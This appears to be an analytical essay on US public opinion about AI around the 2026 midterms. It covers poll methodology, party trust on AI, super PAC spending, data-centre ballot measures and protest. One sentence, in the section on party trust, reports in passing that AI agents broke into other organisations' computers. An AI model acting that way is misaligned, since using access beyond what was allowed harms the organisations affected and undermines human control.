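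Sample quality is also a problem. The Indian sample contained few people with little education, so the survey firm gave some of them weights as high as 17. The weights had a standard deviation of 2.39, which gives a design effect of about 6.7 by a standard formula (1 plus the standard deviation squared). The 2,060 Indian respondents were therefore about as informative as a simple random sample of 307 people, while the 2,036 Chinese respondents were equivalent to about 1,900. Without the weights, Indians did significantly prefer government rules. Only 47% of the Indian respondents passed an attention check, compared with 69% in China, although dropping those who failed barely changed the overall findings.

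Two British surveys suggest how much wording and method alone might change a result. In early 2025, 57% of Britons told Pew by phone that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. In Stone's online survey that December, 18% said they trusted the government to be able to control AI. Controlling AI is harder than regulating it, and Labour lost support between the two surveys. Because two surveys of one country differed by 39 points, a similar gap between China and the United States would not by itself show that the Chinese trust AI companies more.

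## From opinion to votes, laws and protest

Carol, the invented bookkeeper in Ohio, expects AI to do society more harm than good and has no confidence in the companies that make it, but she can still vote as she always has. An attitude affects an election only if voters care enough about the issue to weigh it against others, such as prices and wars, think one party would handle it better, and find a candidate who would act on it. Carol may care more about her grocery bill. She may trust Trump on AI as much as she trusts anyone, or find that both candidates for her House seat promise to protect jobs.

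### Which party people trust with AI

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, two weeks after the companies called for a slowdown, and published the results on 8 October. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers. Most also gave high importance to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm, and about half to promoting innovation.

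In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved. Most of that disapproval probably reflects opinion of Trump in general. Another AP-NORC survey that autumn put his overall approval at 36% and disapproval at 64%, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), so his approval on AI was only about 5 points lower than his overall approval.

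Democrats gained very little from his unpopularity on AI. AP-NORC asked which party people trusted to do a better job on the issue, as NBC News had in March and Navigator Research did a week later.

| Poll (2026) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Neither, or no difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 19 | 20 | 57 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23 | 21 | 56 |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | 32 | 23 | 44 |

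The Washington Times (2026) reports the NBC figures and splits the 57% into 33% who thought both parties inadequate and 24% who saw little difference between them. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party and about 17% trusted both equally. The share of people with no preference between the parties stayed about the same between March and September, even though in that time AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, the companies asked for a slower pace and the president refused.

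The margin of error on a lead is about 4 points in polls of this size, so a lead of one or two points is a tie. Navigator's 9-point Democratic lead is larger than its margin. Part of the difference may arise because Navigator Research reports no category for people who trust both parties equally, so they are counted under other answers. Even in Navigator's poll, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

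Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and that roughly 3 in 10 in each party said neither party was. One interviewee, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but did not expect the Democrats to do a better job.

Opinion can also move quickly. In Navigator's polls, Republicans' net favourability towards AI was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. The October interviews followed a White House summit at which Trump told AI companies they should "self-regulate". He also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", though 59% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. With about 400 Republicans in each wave, the margin of error on a change in net favourability is at least 13 points, so the September dip may have been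 partly noise. If the dip was real, it had mostly reversed within a few weeks, a month before the election.

### How much AI weighed in the vote

In an April survey of senior congressional staffers, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). By the autumn, far more than 6% of voters said AI mattered to them, though the figure depends heavily on the question asked.

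| Poll | Who answered | Measure | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | AI is one of the most important issues in my vote | 35 |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | registered voters | Data-centre construction is extremely important to my vote | 30 |
| CBS News exit polls | midterm voters | Data centres were a major factor | over 50 |

EconoTimes reports the AP-NORC and Gallup figures, which can be compared with those for other issues in the same polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. In the Gallup poll, 47% called Iran extremely important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war as Gallup's leading issues.

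Voters could answer all of these questions without choosing between issues. A person can call ten issues important, and AP-NORC's respondents plainly named several each. The exit poll's "major factor" question is even less demanding, since a voter who chose her candidate mainly because of prices can truthfully say that data centres were a major factor too. When the Associated Press asked some 80,000 voters to name the top issue facing the country, most picked the economy or the state of democracy (WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)).

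By a rough calculation, AI could have moved the national vote only slightly. If the 35% of adults who counted AI among their most important issues felt about the parties as everyone else did in AP-NORC's September poll, then about 8 adults in 100 cared about AI and trusted the Democrats on it, about 7 cared and trusted the Republicans, and about 20 cared but saw no difference. If all 15 with a preference had voted on AI alone, the Democrats would have gained less than a point. With Navigator's 9-point Democratic lead, the gain would have been about 3 points. Most of these people would have voted for the same party anyway, which lowers both estimates. But Saad reports that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, so the people who cared about AI may have leaned further towards the Democrats than assumed here.

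CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) points to a clearer benefit for Democrats. Large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, nationally and in every Senate battleground, and most of the opponents voted for Democrats. But that pattern can appear even if the issue changes no votes. In a group of 100 voters, 52 might choose Democrats and 48 Republicans. If 45 of the Democratic voters and 30 of the Republican voters oppose a local data centre, 60% of opponents will have voted Democratic, whatever their reasons. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so their opposition was not strong enough to pull them away from their party.

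Young voters are the group most likely to have based their vote on AI, because their opinion of it has fallen fastest. In NBC's March poll, the net rating of AI was −44 among men aged 18 to 34 and −41 among women of that age, compared with +2 among men over 50. About 7 in 10 voters under 30 chose the Democratic House candidate in November, while the youngest voters had split roughly evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024. The margin changed by 40 points, but only about one voter in ten was under 30, so the change added about 4 points to the Democrats' national margin. In the AP's early findings, most young voters said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, which suggests the change was connected to him.

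### Campaign money and its results

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI in the midterms. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

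Together the AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million reported in many post-election accounts also includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found on the morning after the vote that the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money probably came from crypto, because that industry spent heavily in Ohio in a failed effort to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. The combined totals are therefore a poor measure of how voters responded to AI money.

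The AI groups' own results were also poor, in races that differed a good deal from one another.

- **New York's 12th District.** In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Nearly 30% of all the AI groups' money went into this one primary. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.
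- **South Carolina's Senate seat.** Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". This was the industry's largest bet on a competitive race in the general election.

Each side could call the New York primary a defeat for the other. The industry had kept out the candidate it most wanted to stop, and Public First had lost despite outspending the industry almost two to one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who wanted stricter rules could vote for either man. Neither leading candidate opposed regulation, so the result could not show how many of those Democrats would have rejected a candidate who did.

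South Carolina did offer a choice, and Andrews attacked her opponent by name over AI, but her win does not show that AI decided the race. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest contests, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the tally includes Republicans whom Public First itself had backed. Republican candidates' positions on AI appear to have mattered much less than their party in a year when about 4 in 10 voters wanted to express opposition to Trump.

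*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why the industry's many wins are weak evidence of its electoral influence. Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending a little on safe candidates buys goodwill in Congress and raises the win rate. Leading the Future followed a similar plan in the general election, putting most of about $10 million into safe seats.

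Even before the vote, the people spending the money had doubts about it. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI super PACs changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Chow similarly concludes that, in the election itself, the groups in favour of faster AI struggled to turn spending into victories.

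Voters had much more effect where they could vote on the matter directly. On the same day, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A ballot measure removes two of the obstacles that keep opinion from affecting elections. Voters don't have to decide which party is better on AI, and a Republican can vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. The results overstate national opposition, because campaigners probably get questions onto the ballot most often where opposition is already strong.

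### Whether agreement on rules survives the split in trust

Democrats and Republicans trust AI companies and the government to different degrees, but they agree about many of the rules for AI. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties gave high importance to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats ranked the environment higher than Republicans did, while Republicans ranked economic growth and competition with China higher.

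Quinnipiac's September poll of 1,202 adults found that 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, EconoTimes reports. Even without results by party, these totals imply a minimum level of Republican support. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and the 14% of respondents who did not support the standards were all Republicans, then the other 16 of every 30 Republicans, or 53%, supported them. The true share must be higher, because some of the 14% were surely Democrats or independents. By the same reasoning, at least 70% of Republicans considered guardrails important.

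Earlier polls point the same way. The parties barely differed on making companies prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it, or on letting companies lead on safety standards, but in September they were far apart on whether companies should stop or slow down. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, so answers to that question partly reflected views of him. People can support independent standards without siding with Trump or his opponents. A Democrat who trusts neither OpenAI nor the current administration can accept a standards body independent of both, and so can a Republican who thinks the companies are greedy.

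Agreement is weaker on whether Washington should override state AI laws, which is the main demand of Leading the Future. Republican politicians are split over it, and Republican voters only narrowly opposed the Trump-backed bill in a Demand Progress poll that didn't mention him. The opponents' small lead could vanish once these voters learned that he backed it.

Turning this agreement into federal law would require Republican votes. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If Democrats hold 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House, they would need 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers have contradicted Trump on AI's dangers, but saying so to a broadcaster is much less risky than voting against the president. Republican members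 also know that most of their voters who dislike data centres voted for them anyway. State legislatures and local ballots are a quicker route for opponents of the industry, which is one reason the industry wants federal law to override the states.

### Protest, boycotts and hostility to individuals

Far more people have voted against AI projects than have marched against AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Many people who worry about AI may feel there is nothing they can do. A Minnesota truck driver, who mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

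A large boycott would reduce AI use, but use has risen. In Navigator's October poll, 56% of respondents used AI at least weekly, up 7 points from December, while the share who never used it stayed at about 22%. Some of the 22% may be refusing on principle, but there is no sign that their number is growing. People who object to AI also have trouble avoiding it, because employers require it and search engines include it.

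The essay *Artificial Debates* predicts that this quiet will not last. It argues that hostility to AI will become a movement when an ambitious politician organises it, and that the movement will demand a ban because radical messages spread more easily than moderate ones. In a British survey it cites, the two groups of voters most hostile to AI made up 45% of the population, and even the friendliest group was split between excitement and concern. Few people would turn up to defend a data centre. The essay adds that nobody has made a case for AI that ordinary voters find convincing. A comparison of experts with the public supports this, finding that 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned, against 11% of the public.

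The midterms support part of this argument. Andrews won after using a data centre as an insult, and local campaigners showed that they could bring out a majority against a project. The prediction of a ban is weaker. Most voters in AIPI's poll preferred compulsory safety measures to a ban when offered both, so a politician who promised only a ban would be vulnerable to a rival with a milder plan. No large party has yet adopted a ban as policy, and the politicians who come closest, such as Sanders with his pause on data centres, want to stop construction rather than the technology.

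Hostility towards individuals is concentrated on two executives, Zuckerberg and Musk. In Navigator's October poll, 27% of respondents viewed Zuckerberg favourably and 53% unfavourably, compared with 36% and 56% for Musk. Republicans were net favourable towards Musk by 31 points and net unfavourable towards Zuckerberg by 12. Altman was unfamiliar to 65% of respondents and Amodei to 83%, although Amodei's call for a slowdown had led the news three weeks earlier. A movement that focused its opposition on one person would probably choose Musk, and would lose most Republicans as a result.

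Disliking an AI executive is very different from accepting threats or violence against one. Polls about such threats and violence are easy to misread, because so few people accept them that careless answers can outnumber sincere ones. Suppose a poll asks 1,000 people whether threatening an AI executive is ever justified, and 3% sincerely think it is. Two of the four possible answers count as tolerance. If 100 people click at random, about 50 of them will choose a tolerant answer. Another 27 of the 900 careful respondents will choose one sincerely, so the poll will report about 8%, more than double the true share. If young people click carelessly more often than old people, the poll will show them as more tolerant even if both groups hold the same views.

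Vague wording also inflates estimates of support for violence. "Violence" can mean throwing an egg or firing a gun, and "ever justified" invites people to think of exceptions such as self-defence. A respondent can also say she understands why a man who lost his job sent a threat without saying he was right to send it. Pollsters get more useful answers when they describe one specific act, ask what punishment it deserves, and drop people who fail an attention check. They should also ask about executives in another unpopular industry, such as health insurance, because a figure for AI alone cannot show whether AI is the reason. Some people will hide their approval from any pollster, which lowers the estimates.

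Even an accurate figure would be a poor guide to the danger. Three per cent of American adults is about 8 million people, and nearly all of them will never threaten anyone. One person is enough to carry out an attack, and a survey of 1,000 people will almost certainly miss that person.
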